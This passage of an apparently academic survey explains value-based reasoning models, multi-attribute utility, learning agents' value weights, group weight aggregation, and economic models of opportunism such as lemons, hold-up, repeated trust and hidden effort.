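Luo derives promotion from the formula that stands for the value, whereas here the modeller writes in the labels directly. The modeller can therefore include values that nobody can define precisely, but the system doesn't check whether the labels are right. Because each label belongs to a pair of states, the states have to record whether the buyer knew about the crack. Both sales in the table leave the buyer with the cup and the seller with ten euros, so without that record they would be the same step and honesty would have the same label in both.

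### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

Economists test theories of motivation with two games. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. A dictator who cares only about money keeps it all. If both players in the ultimatum game care only about money, the first offers as little as possible and the second accepts.

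*Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2008) cites experiments in which about 70% of dictators gave something away, and the usual transfer was around a quarter of the money. In one study with $10 to divide, 79% gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3.

In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, the dictator has 100 units, five ways to divide them and five values: the dictator's own money, the other player's money, the pleasure of giving, the wish not to look mean, and equality. More money is always better, but a gift of any size satisfies the value of giving. They write out the arguments for and against each division and work out which rankings of the values would support it. They assume that dictators care more about their own money than about the other player's.

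- A dictator who keeps everything must rank their own money above all the other values.
- A dictator who keeps 70 ranks giving or image above their own money, and their own money above equality.
- A dictator who splits the money equally must rank equality above giving and both players' money.

Nearly all the subjects in experiments make one of these three choices.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon published a model with Peter McBurney in 2012 that also covers the ultimatum game, and they summarize it in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*. The values are each player's money, each player's contentment, generosity and equality. Accepting a low offer promotes both players' money but demotes equality and the responder's contentment. A responder who ranks equality or their own contentment above money therefore has a reason to reject the offer, which would be inexplicable if only money counted.

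Across 37 papers on the game, proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Results varied much more between small societies. The Hadza rejected 43% of offers of a fifth or less. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, though more than three quarters of their offers were below 30%. Machiguenga families work mostly by themselves, whereas the whale hunters of Lamalera, who offered 58% on average, go to sea in crews of a dozen or more. The model's explanation is that people bring to the game a ranking of values formed in everyday life.

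These results count against money as the only motive, but an economist could add fairness and generosity to the utility function. Atkinson and Bench-Capon concede that a weighted utility might account for the same choices. Their better argument is that the value-based model takes account of how the game begins. The economist Nicholas Bardsley found that allowing dictators to take the other player's money could reverse their generosity. If utility depends only on the final division, a player should choose the same division however the money is divided at the start. In the value-based model, the labels depend on the state before as well as the state after. When the other player starts with all the money, nothing the dictator does counts as giving, because the other player's money cannot increase.

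A single fixed ranking can then produce both generosity and its reversal. Applying the model's labels to four dictators gives these choices:

| Ranked first, with own money second | Both start with nothing | The other player starts with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Own money (nothing above it) | keeps 100 | takes 100 |
| Giving | keeps 70 | takes 100 |
| Not looking mean | keeps 70 | takes 70 |
| Equality | keeps 50 | takes 50, or 70 if any gain in equality will do |

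The second and third dictators behave the same way in the standard game and can be told apart only in the taking game. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, review a growing experimental literature and also conclude that utilities based on outcomes cannot describe all social behaviour. They do not attribute this failure to expected utility maximization, so a utility function that depends on more than outcomes remains an option.

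The ultimatum model has a weakness of its own, which is that the proposer has to guess how the responder ranks values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon admit that such guesses are hard to justify. They replace them with a probability for each response and weights for the proposer's own values, and illustrate the method with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Take a player who values the other's money half as much as their own, and count gains and losses from the 1 that defection guarantees. If the other player cooperates with probability p, then:

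```
cooperate:  p × (2 + ½×2)  +  (1 − p) × (−1 + ½×4)  =  1 + 2p
defect:     p × (4 − ½×1)  +  (1 − p) × 0           =  3.5p
```

Cooperation is better when p is below two thirds. Oddly, this player should cooperate with people who probably won't, because a lone cooperator gives the other player a large gain. If the player also loses 1 to guilt for defecting against a cooperator, defection yields only 2.5p and cooperation is always better. A ranking alone would not be enough to derive either result.

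### Rankings chosen after the event

The main objection is that a ranking chosen after the event can fit almost any choice, so it does not explain the choice if that choice is the only evidence for it. Five values can be strictly ordered in 120 ways. Some of these orderings fit a dictator who keeps everything, some fit an equal split, and those that rank the other player's money above the dictator's own and above equality fit a dictator who gives everything away.

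The reply is that a ranking has to hold across cases, which is a real constraint in law. *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research* (Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner, 2013) describes how Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor construct theories to explain a whole set of precedents together. The preferences between values derived from those precedents then apply to new cases.

A precedent can support more than one reading. In *Keeble v Hickergill* (1707), Keeble lured ducks to a pond he rented and sold them for food, and Hickergill scared them away with guns out of malice. The court found for Keeble, either because he was earning a living or because he was on his own land. In *Young v Hitchens* (1844), Young, a commercial fisherman, had spread his net in open water, so only the first reading favours him. He lost, which counts against that reading, though its defenders can answer that Hitchens was fishing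 for a living too.

The dictator game allows a similar test. Given the model's labels, no fixed ranking lets a player keep everything in the standard game and then leave the other player something in the taking game, so anyone who did both would refute the claim that one ranking explains both choices. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon also suggest that the taking game may change the ranking, since starting with nothing looks unfair and could make equality seem more important. If the ranking can change between games, no pair of choices counts against the model. They also follow Searle in holding that people typically form their preferences by reasoning about what to do. That may well be true, but a ranking that someone works out for one decision need not carry over to the next.

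Modellers can also choose values that make a model fit the behaviour it is meant to explain. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the old puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time. Their farmer solves it without planning ahead, by picking the move that best promotes his values at each step. One of these values is "progress", which he demotes by returning to an earlier state and, to a lesser extent, by rowing a possession back. Because the values suit the puzzle so well, the farmer's success is weak evidence that people reason this way.

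The experimental evidence also comes mostly from fitting known results. Atkinson and Bench-Capon show that a profile with a high weight on either generosity or the responder's contentment leads to equal offers, while a profile with money alone leads to low offers. They associate these three profiles with cooperative societies, trading societies and societies that are neither, respectively, and the pattern roughly matches the offers that anthropologists had already recorded. They also propose a stricter test, in which researchers first establish people's values, for example with a questionnaire, and then compare how they play with what their values predict.

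## Values as measured and weighted quantities

A seller might mention a crack in the goods if honesty costs one euro but keep quiet if it costs nine. No ranking of wealth and honesty describes this seller, because neither value always comes first. Other models therefore measure how far an outcome serves each value and give each value a weight, so that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another if it is large enough.

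### The additive formula

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the standard account in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a textbook of decision analysis. They describe an outcome by its attributes, such as price and quality, and their method goes by the name of multi-attribute utility. Each attribute gets its own utility, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. In the simplest version, the utility of the whole outcome is a weighted sum:

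```
u(x₁, …, xₙ)  =  k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

uᵢ   the utility of attribute i, from 0 to 1
kᵢ   the weight of attribute i (the weights add up to 1)
```

Suppose the seller of a cracked cup values money, measured from 0 to 10 euros, and honesty, scored 0 for selling the cup without mentioning the crack and 1 for anything else. Money has a weight of 0.6 and honesty 0.4, and each additional euro adds the same value. A buyer who knows about the crack will pay five euros for the cup as an ornament.

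| Option | Money | Honesty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell silently for ten euros | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mention the crack and sell for five | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Keep the cup | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The seller mentions the crack. If the honest price fell below €3.33, the silent sale would win.

The weights depend on the ranges of the attributes. If the money scale ran to 20 euros, the same seller would need weights of 0.75 and 0.25, because the step from worst to best would be worth twice as much. A weight of 0.6 for money therefore means little without the range. Asking people how important money is to them will not produce usable weights, so a modeller has to ask about trade-offs, such as how low the honest price could go before the seller would rather keep quiet.

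The formula also requires additive independence, which means that when the agent compares gambles, only the chances of each attribute taken separately may matter, not how the attributes are combined. Suppose a thirsty buyer wants tea and a cup, and can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings tea without a cup and tails brings a cup without tea. Both tosses offer an even chance of tea and an even chance of a cup, so the additive formula scores them equally whatever the weights. But the buyer prefers the first, since tea is not much use without a cup.

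Keeney and Raiffa have a second formula for such cases. It needs only the weaker condition that the agent's preferences between gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the level of the other:

```
u  =  k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂
```

If tea alone and a cup alone are each worth 0.1, the last term adds 0.8 when the buyer has both. The first toss then scores 0.5 and the second 0.1. The computational models of value below still use plain weighted sums, mostly because these are easier to learn and read.

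### Turning fairness into a number

Money already has a scale, but fairness does not. Osman and d'Inverno supply one with a value taxonomy, a diagram that leads from an abstract value down to conditions a computer can check. Their example is again the online community whose members help one another, through an app called uHelp. Part of the app's taxonomy for fairness looks like this:

```
fairness
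 ├─ reciprocity
 │    └─ balanced give and take
 │         ├─ [offers of help keep pace with requests]
 │         └─ [help given keeps pace with requests]
 └─ fair treatment
      ├─ balanced division of labour
      │    └─ [tasks fall evenly on the volunteers]
      └─ fitting reward
```

The lines in square brackets are properties, which can appear only at the bottom. Nobody has defined one for "fitting reward", so that branch cannot yet affect any calculation. The two properties under "balanced give and take" show how a definition can go wrong. If the app at first counted only help given, members who kept volunteering but were never chosen would lose the right to ask for help. The community would then add a property that counts offers.

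Each entry has an importance between −1 and 1, where a negative number means opposition. People seldom rate every entry, so a program fills in the gaps using the rule that an entry's importance is the average for the entries directly below it. Ratings vary by community. For example, the community that supports old people rates the two reciprocity properties 0 and the even spread of tasks 0.9.

The next step is to measure how far a property holds. For the first property, Osman and d'Inverno use a ratio of requests to offers, but the printed ratio is inverted and rates the greediest member as the fairest. Their prose implies offers divided by requests. With that version, a ratio of 1 scores 0, a chosen maximum scores 1, and a member who only makes requests scores −1. If the maximum is 3, a member with six offers and four requests has a ratio of 1.5 and scores (1.5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.25.

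Alignment with the value combines these scores:

```
alignment  =  ( I₁s₁ + … + Iₙsₙ ) / n

Iᵢ   the importance of property i
sᵢ   how far property i holds
```

In the example, the offers property has importance 1 and holds to degree 0.5, and the even spread of tasks has importance 0.5 and holds to degree 0.9. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475.

Dividing by the number of properties gives odd results. A community that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75. Adding a third property with an importance of 0 would cut the score from 0.475 to 0.32, and Osman and d'Inverno's definitions keep such properties in the taxonomy. Dividing by the total importance, here 1.5, solves both problems and raises the score from 0.475 to 0.63. They offer their formula only as a simple first choice, so it is easy to change.

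The formula uses only the properties, so the importance of "fairness" itself does not affect the score. The upper entries are there mainly to help people discuss what the value should mean in their community.

### Grounding and weighing

The taxonomy mixes two kinds of judgement, since its numbers reflect both what fairness means and how much people care about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep them apart. A grounding measures how far each outcome serves each value. A value system then ranks the outcomes according to how the agent weighs the values. (They use "value system" for the resulting ranking of outcomes, though the weights do the job that the ordering of values does in Luo's model.)

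In one example, a driver choosing between two routes gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. The routes' scores are negative because they represent time and fuel used.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, even though efficiency has the larger weight and the city route is more efficient. Under a lexicographic rule, the driver would take the city route.

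Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units. If the efficiency scores are in hours, converting them to minutes changes the sums to −218 for the city and −253.2 for the motorway, and the driver with the same weights now goes through the city. The seller's money scale has the same problem.

Keeping grounding separate shows what two drivers disagree about. They may agree that the motorway saves fuel but disagree about whether the saving is worth the time. This again assumes everyone interprets each value in much the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit that this assumption fails for some values, including fairness, and in multicultural societies.

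### Learning the grounding and the weights

Their method learns the grounding first, from comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as a drive across town. For each value, it works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of trajectories, each with a number y between 0 and 1 that records how much better the first serves the value than the second. A y of 0.5 means that they serve it equally.
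2. Have a neural network assign a reward to each step, and add up the rewards along each trajectory.
3. Convert the two totals into a predicted y.
4. Adjust the network to bring the predictions closer to the recorded numbers, and repeat.

The conversion uses the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

```
y  =  exp(A) / ( exp(A) + exp(B) )

A, B   the total rewards of the first and second trajectory
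```

For the two routes, y is 0.57 in favour of the city on efficiency and 0.69 in favour of the motorway on sustainability. The weighted sum depends on the sizes of these gaps, and recording only which route is better on each value would not show that the second gap is larger.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the numbers perfectly and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, then for each value, the learned totals differ from the true ones only by a constant. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's score doesn't change any comparison, so the learned grounding is as good as the true one for those trajectories.

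People cannot usually supply such exact numbers, so the paper suggests having them rate trajectories on a scale and converting the ratings. The proof does not cover this well, because it allows the learned scores to be rescaled only by the same factor for every value. If one point on the comfort scale stands for a bigger difference than one point on the safety scale, the weights learned later will be wrong.

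The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent is after from what it does:

1. Count how often the agent takes each action in each state.
2. Start with arbitrary weights, and combine the learned rewards for the separate values into one reward.
3. Work out how an agent pursuing that reward would behave, and how often it would take each action in each state.
4. Change the weights to reduce the difference between the two sets of counts, and go back to step 3.

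For example, if a driver uses fuel-saving roads more often than the current weights predict, the weight on sustainability goes up.

### Tests in simulated worlds

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in two settings, running each experiment ten times. In Firefighters, which has 1,200 possible states, an agent deals with a burning building. Its two values are professionalism, meaning good practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives above all else. For instance, finding out more when little is known about the building scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. In Roadworld, drivers cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld.

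Each accuracy figure below is the share of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories that the learned model ordered correctly. The ranges cover agents with different weights.

| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with learned grounding and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with learned grounding and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Average error in the visit counts | below 0.005 | 0 |
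| Largest error in a single weight | 0.002 | about 0.22 |

These are best-case figures. The second stage used exact visit frequencies, calculated from the rules the simulated agents followed, while in a real application they would have to be estimated from a limited number of observed trips. The agents also chose by weighted sums, as the method assumes.

The only comparison in that paper is between the learned grounding and the true one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to groups of agents with similar weights and compares its new method, SVSL-P, with three baselines. It uses a smaller Firefighters world and a second world in which a car must reach its destination, respect pedestrians and avoid bumps. SVSL-P collects the agents' comparisons of new trajectories as it learns, while SVSL learns values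 from a fixed set of comparisons. PbMORL also collects new comparisons, but for any possible weighting of the values, and does not look for groups. EQL is given the true rewards, so it shows the best result to be expected.

| Method | Wrong comparisons, Firefighters | Wrong comparisons, car | Utility loss, Firefighters | Utility loss, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQL | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| SVSL | 8.5% | 22.9% | 46.7 | 18.6 |
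| PbMORL | 7.8% | 11.0% | 1.24 | 1.78 |
| SVSL-P | 3.2% | 9.2% | 0.17 | 1.52 |

The first two columns give the share of the agents' own comparisons that their group's model got wrong. Utility loss is the most utility that can be lost, under any weighting of the values, when the agents follow the learned behaviour instead of the best available.

The fixed comparisons gave poor results, especially on utility loss. SVSL got over 90% of the Firefighters comparisons right, yet an agent trained on its rewards behaved incompetently, because the rewards were wrong in situations the comparisons did not cover. SVSL-P clearly outperformed PbMORL in Firefighters, but in the car world their difference in utility loss was smaller than the variation between runs. SVSL-P also sorted 28 cars with 14 different weightings into only four to six groups, which probably accounts for some of its errors.

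### Different weights, same behaviour

One objection to inferring values from behaviour is that many different rewards can explain the same choices. If an agent always picks action a when b and c are also available, any reward that ranks a highest fits, so we can't tell from its choices whether it prefers b to c. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give this example as their reason for learning the grounding from comparisons, which can include b against c.

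The comparisons do not settle the weights, however, because the second stage still relies on behaviour alone. In Roadworld, roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares about one looks much like a driver who cares about the other. One simulated driver had these weights:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

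The learned weights led to the same routes, apart from ties, even though they include a positive weight for sustainability, which the driver does not care about.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that their method is not guaranteed to recover the original weights when values are correlated. They argue that it does not need to, because the aim is a model that ranks outcomes as the agent does. Even for this driver, the model put 95% of random pairs in the right order.

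That is a good answer as long as the roads stay the same. Suppose a new road saves one unit of time, is equally comfortable and burns four more units of fuel. The real driver takes it, for a gain of 0.67. The learned model scores the change at 0.447 − 4 × 0.148, or about −0.15, and so rejects the road. Similarly, a model trained on sales to regular customers could confuse the seller who values honesty with the one who only fears gossip, and would be wrong about one of them when the tourist arrives.

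The answer also weakens one of the main reasons to use a weighted sum. The paper recommends linear weights partly because people can read them to see how important each value is to an agent, but in Roadworld that reading would be wrong about this driver. Observing choices where the values conflict, such as trips on fast roads that burn a lot of fuel, would help.

### Combining several agents' weights

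A group that has to act together may need a single set of weights. Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues choose the set that lies closest to the members' own, an approach that Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, describe and criticize. For one value, the group's weight w is the number that minimizes

```
|w₁ − w|ᵖ + … + |wₙ − w|ᵖ

w₁, …, wₙ   the members' own weights
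p           how heavily large disagreements count
```

With p = 1, the result is the median, which makes the total distance as small as possible. With p = 2 it is the mean. As p grows without limit, only the largest distance matters, and the result is the midpoint between the two extremes. Suppose three people give honesty weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1:

| Rule | Group weight | Distance from 0.9 | Distance from 0.8 | Distance from 0.1 | Total |
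|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (p = 1) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mean (p = 2) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Midpoint (p = ∞) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The median favours the majority, and it would stay the same if the third person held any other weight below 0.8. The midpoint favours whoever would otherwise be furthest from the result, here the third person, at the expense of the other two. The mean lies between the two and gives the third person some influence, but less than the midpoint does. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the median rule utilitarian and the midpoint rule egalitarian.

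The rules also differ in how much they reward exaggeration. If the third person claims a weight of 0, the median stays at 0.8, the mean falls to 0.57 and the midpoint to 0.45. The midpoint best protects a lone dissenter, but it is therefore also the easiest rule for that person to exploit.

With three or more values, taking the median weight for each value separately can produce group weights that do not add up to 1. If three people each give a weight of 0.8 to a different value and 0.1 to each of the other two, every median is 0.1, and the group's weights add up to 0.3. The weights then have to be chosen together or rescaled.

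Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues object that a single compromise may represent nobody. In the example, nobody holds the mean view of 0.6, or one very close to it. In their alternative, each agent states its value system and how far it is willing to move from it. Agents whose positions are close enough form links. Each agent then moves towards those it is linked to, while its original position pulls it back, and links break when positions drift too far apart. The process ends with one or more groups, each with its own agreement.

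The pull back is stronger for values the agent weighs heavily. Suppose honesty and wealth are the only two values, and the three people give wealth weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, leaving 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for honesty. If everyone is willing to move any distance, the formula puts the group's weight for honesty at about 0.53. If they are willing to move only a little, the first two settle on about 0.88 and the third stays at 0.1.

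The method was applied to 876 people who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The narrowest limits on movement produced 45 groups, wider limits produced 8 and then 3, and the widest produced one. One of the eight groups ranked supplying sustainable energy to the whole country first among six options, and another ranked it last. In European Values Study data on 36 countries, an intermediate limit produced two groups. One was mostly Western European and gave more weight to permissiveness. The other was mostly Eastern European but included Italy and Portugal, and it gave more weight to religiosity.

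Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that members were substantially closer to their group's agreement than to the single compromise. Some of this improvement is automatic, because smaller groups of similar people can always agree on something closer to what each of them wants, and a group of one has no disagreement at all. The researchers also measured closeness with the formula that their own method maximizes, while the rival method minimizes a different distance. A council can use the groups to see where its citizens disagree, and could adopt different policies in different areas if like-minded people live near one another. To choose one policy for everybody, it would still need a way to weigh the groups against each other.

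## Opportunism as strategic self-interest in economics and game theory

Economists usually model opportunism by assigning each party a payoff for every outcome, specifying who knows what, and working out which action gives each party the highest payoff. A party cheats if cheating is that action. The payoff is a single number, like the total score in a weighted model, but economists start from the total and seldom ask how much each value, such as wealth or honesty, contributes to it.

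### Self-interest with guile

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, defines opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile" and contrasts it with two milder attitudes. Simply self-interested people drive the hardest bargain they can, but they answer questions truthfully and keep their promises. Obedient people pursue no interests of their own and carry out whatever plan someone gives them. Opportunists may lie, steal or cheat, though Williamson thinks they more often rely on subtler deceit, such as disclosing only part of what they know.

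A merely self-interested seller would charge as much as possible for the cracked cup but would admit to the crack if the buyer asked. It is less clear whether the seller must mention the crack to a buyer who never asks. Williamson counts passive deceit as opportunism, so staying silent probably qualifies.

The argument for taking opportunism seriously begins with the limits of foresight. People try to act rationally, but they cannot foresee everything that might happen over the life of a contract, let alone write it all down. For this reason, Williamson (2009) argues in *Transaction Cost Economics*, all complex contracts are incomplete. Sooner or later something happens that the contract does not cover, and the parties have to decide what to do.

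Among honest people this would do little harm. They could add a general clause in which both sides promise to share all relevant information, do whatever maximizes their joint profit, and divide the gains in an agreed ratio. Such a promise is easy to make, but an opportunist will break it when that pays. Serious trouble therefore requires both limited foresight and opportunism:

| | Unlimited foresight | Limited foresight |
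|---|---|---|
| Nobody is opportunistic | No problem | A general clause fills the gaps |
| Some people are opportunistic | The contract covers every case | Gaps remain, and some people exploit them |

Williamson (1993) grants in *Opportunism and its Critics* that most people give little or no thought to cheating most of the time. His argument requires only a minority of opportunists who are hard to identify beforehand. A cooperative that takes every member's word will suffer if some members lie, so it has to screen applicants or penalize cheats. Williamson quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought sanctions were needed mainly to protect people who obey the rules voluntarily from those who would not. Machiavelli, who held the same view of human nature, advised his prince to break promises whenever keeping them was against his interest. Williamson calls that a primitive response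 and instead recommends commitments that both sides can believe.

On this account, most complex contracts and most hierarchies exist because of opportunism. Hodgson (2004) replies in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* that honest misunderstandings would cause many of the same problems. Williamson also wrote, in a 1979 passage that Hodgson reprints, that even among less opportunistic people "most have their price". The seller who admits to a crack when honesty costs one euro, but not when it costs nine, has a price in this sense, unlike a seller who ranks honesty strictly above wealth.

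### Hidden quality

George Akerlof published the best-known model of hidden quality in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. The same reasoning works for cups. Suppose a sound cup is worth 10 to a buyer and 6 to its owner, while a broken one is worth nothing to either. Each sale of a sound cup then creates a gain of 4. Owners know which cups are sound, but buyers cannot tell, so they will pay at most the average worth of the cups on sale. Let q be the share of cups that are sound:

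```
average worth to a buyer  =  10 × q + 0 × (1 − q)  =  10q
least an owner will accept for a sound cup  =  6

sound cups sell only if  10q ≥ 6,  that is,  q ≥ 0.6
```

The table shows what happens in a market with 100 cups.

| Sound cups | Most a buyer will pay for any cup | Owners of sound cups | Total gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | sell | 320 |
| 60 | 6 | just willing to sell | 240 |
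| 50 | 5 | keep their cups | 0 |

In the last row, the sound cups leave the market and only broken ones remain. Buyers work this out and pay nothing. Fifty sales that would have benefited both sides never happen, for a loss of 200.

In this model, the owners of broken cups only have to put them on the stall at the same price as the others, and nobody has to lie. If everyone were simply self-interested, buyers could ask whether a cup was sound and believe the answer, and every sound cup would sell.

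Even when the market survives, honest owners get less for their cups because of dishonest owners. If 80 of the 100 cups are sound and buyers compete, the price is 8, and buyers break even on average. Every owner who sells gets 8, though a broken cup is worthless and buyers would bid 10 for a sound one if they could recognize it.

A moderate amount of honesty can keep the market from failing. Suppose only half of all cups are sound, but a third of the people with broken cups throw them away instead of selling them. Of every 100 cups, 50 sound ones and about 33 broken ones go on sale. About 60% of the cups on sale are then sound, which is just enough.

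With more grades of quality, the better goods can disappear from the market one grade at a time. Suppose there are equal numbers of fine, plain and broken cups, worth 10, 5 and 0 to buyers and 8, 4 and 0 to their owners. The average cup is worth 5 to a buyer, so the owners of fine cups withdraw them. The remaining cups are worth 2.5 to a buyer on average, so the owners of plain cups withdraw theirs too.

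### Hold-up

In the next model, neither side hides anything from the other. A supplier can make a part that is worth 10 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. Making it requires an investment of 6, which the supplier cannot recover. The supplier and the buyer agree on a price of 8, so each expects to gain 2.

Once the supplier has spent the 6, the buyer demands a new price. If they fail to agree, the supplier has a useless part and the buyer has no part, so they are now bargaining over the full 10. An even split gives a price of 5.

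| | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the price of 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| They renegotiate to 5 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| The supplier never invests | 0 | 0 |

The supplier accepts 5 because the 6 is already spent and 5 is better than nothing. A supplier who foresees this will not invest, and the gain of 4 is lost. The buyer would also be better off if it could bind itself to pay the 8.

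Agreeing on a higher price does not help, because the renegotiated price does not depend on the agreed one. An unconditional advance payment does not help either. If the buyer pays 3 in advance and 5 on delivery, the supplier ends up with 2 if it invests and 3 if it keeps the advance and does nothing. The buyer would have to make the advance depend on the investment, for example by paying for the machine directly.

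The problem shrinks as the part becomes useful to other buyers. If the supplier could sell it elsewhere for s, the buyer would have to offer s plus half of what remains, or 5 + s/2. That covers the investment once s is at least 2. Williamson calls an investment "specific" to the extent that it loses value outside the relationship, and treats this as the most important difference between transactions. A buyer may have dozens of suppliers to choose from before signing, but once one of them has invested, the two depend on each other and competition no longer protects either.

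A court that enforced the price of 8 would also solve the problem, but an incomplete contract can give the buyer a way around that price. Suppose the buyer redesigns its product, and the part now needs a small alteration that the contract never mentioned. The buyer can then refuse the original part and reopen price negotiations. Guile is useful here, since the buyer may exaggerate the need for the redesign. Williamson observes that requests to change a price arouse more suspicion than requests to change a quantity. A lower price simply moves money from the seller to the buyer, while a buyer who asks for fewer specialized parts probably does need fewer, since it has no other supplier.

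A supplier who only suspects a hold-up will charge for the risk. If the supplier needs 6 to break even and has a one-half chance of having to accept 5, the agreed price must be 7 for the average to be 6. Williamson makes this point in a 1993 paper with a simple scheme in which the parties settle the price, the hazard and the safeguards together, and a buyer who offers a good safeguard gets a lower price.

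Another remedy is for the buyer to acquire the supplier, and Williamson predicts that firms will tend to make highly specialized parts themselves. Acquisition creates new opportunities to cheat. The owner may promise to let the supply division keep its profits, but can shift them elsewhere because it controls the accounts. The division's managers may promise to look after the machines, but can neglect them for a long time before the damage shows. Williamson uses these difficulties to explain why the whole economy does not end up inside one firm.

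### Repeated trust

People who deal with each other repeatedly have more to lose by cheating. Suppose a buyer decides in each round whether to trust a seller. If the buyer does, the seller earns 2 in that round by honouring the trust or 3 by cheating, but after being cheated the buyer never returns and the seller earns nothing more. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ to the seller today, where δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

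```
honour every time:  2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …  =  2 / (1 − δ)
cheat now:          3 + 0 + 0 + …     =  3

honouring is at least as good if   2 / (1 − δ)  ≥  3

2  ≥  3 − 3δ

δ  ≥  1/3
```

Waiting a few rounds before cheating does not change the answer, because the seller faces the same choice in every round. Honouring is therefore stable when the discount factor is at least one third.

The discount factor can also include the chance that there will be another round. Suppose the seller values a euro next month at 90 cents. If a customer has an even chance of returning, the discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the seller deals honestly. If the chance is 30%, the factor is 0.27, and the seller cheats. For a tourist who will never return, the factor is zero, and the seller cheats again. The seller's character and the payoffs in each round are the same in all three cases.

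If the payoff from cheating is T instead of 3, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 2/T. Cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 when T is 4, and at least 0.8 when T is 10. A partnership can therefore last for years and break down the first time cheating offers a large gain. Williamson expects much the same pattern. In his view, most people do what they say without calculating whether they benefit, and strategic behaviour becomes important when something disrupts a contract and defecting offers a large gain.

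*Learning to trust strangers* (Courtois and Tazdaït, 2011) notes that the economists David Kreps and Michihiro Kandori regard repetition as the natural remedy for a lack of trust. But repetition can fail. If both sides know which round is the last, the seller will cheat in it, so the buyer will not trust the seller in that round. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Distrust is also stable at any discount factor, since a buyer who expects cheating stays away and never learns otherwise. Forgiveness makes cheating more attractive. If the buyer stays away for only one round, a seller who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so honesty requires a discount factor of at least one half.

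### Hidden effort

Principal-agent theory studies situations in which one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. As with hidden quality, one side knows something the other does not, but here it is how hard the agent works after the deal. Insurers call this problem moral hazard, since people with insurance may take less care, and call hidden quality adverse selection.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden effort with a gold mine. The mine makes $2,000 if the miner finds a lot of gold and $500 otherwise. The chance of finding a lot is two thirds if the miner works hard and one third if not. Hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $10. The owner sees the gold but not the effort, and cannot pay a negative wage.

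With a flat wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner pays nothing and makes $1,000 on average. A bonus for a good find can change this. If the bonus is w, then:

```
work hard:  (2/3)w − 10
shirk:      (1/3)w

hard work is at least as good if  (1/3)w ≥ 10,  that is,  w ≥ 30
```

Rauba and colleagues put the minimum bonus at $100, but $30 is enough for a miner who cares only about average pay. With a $30 bonus, the owner's average profit is $1,480. If the owner could see the effort and pay $10 for it directly, the profit would be $1,490. The $10 difference goes to the miner, who gets an average bonus of $20 for effort that costs $10.

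The theory usually assumes that the agent also dislikes risk. Even a hard-working miner has a one in three chance of finding little gold and earning nothing, and will want compensation for that. A bigger share of the output gives the agent more reason to work but exposes the agent to more risk, so the best contract balances the two.

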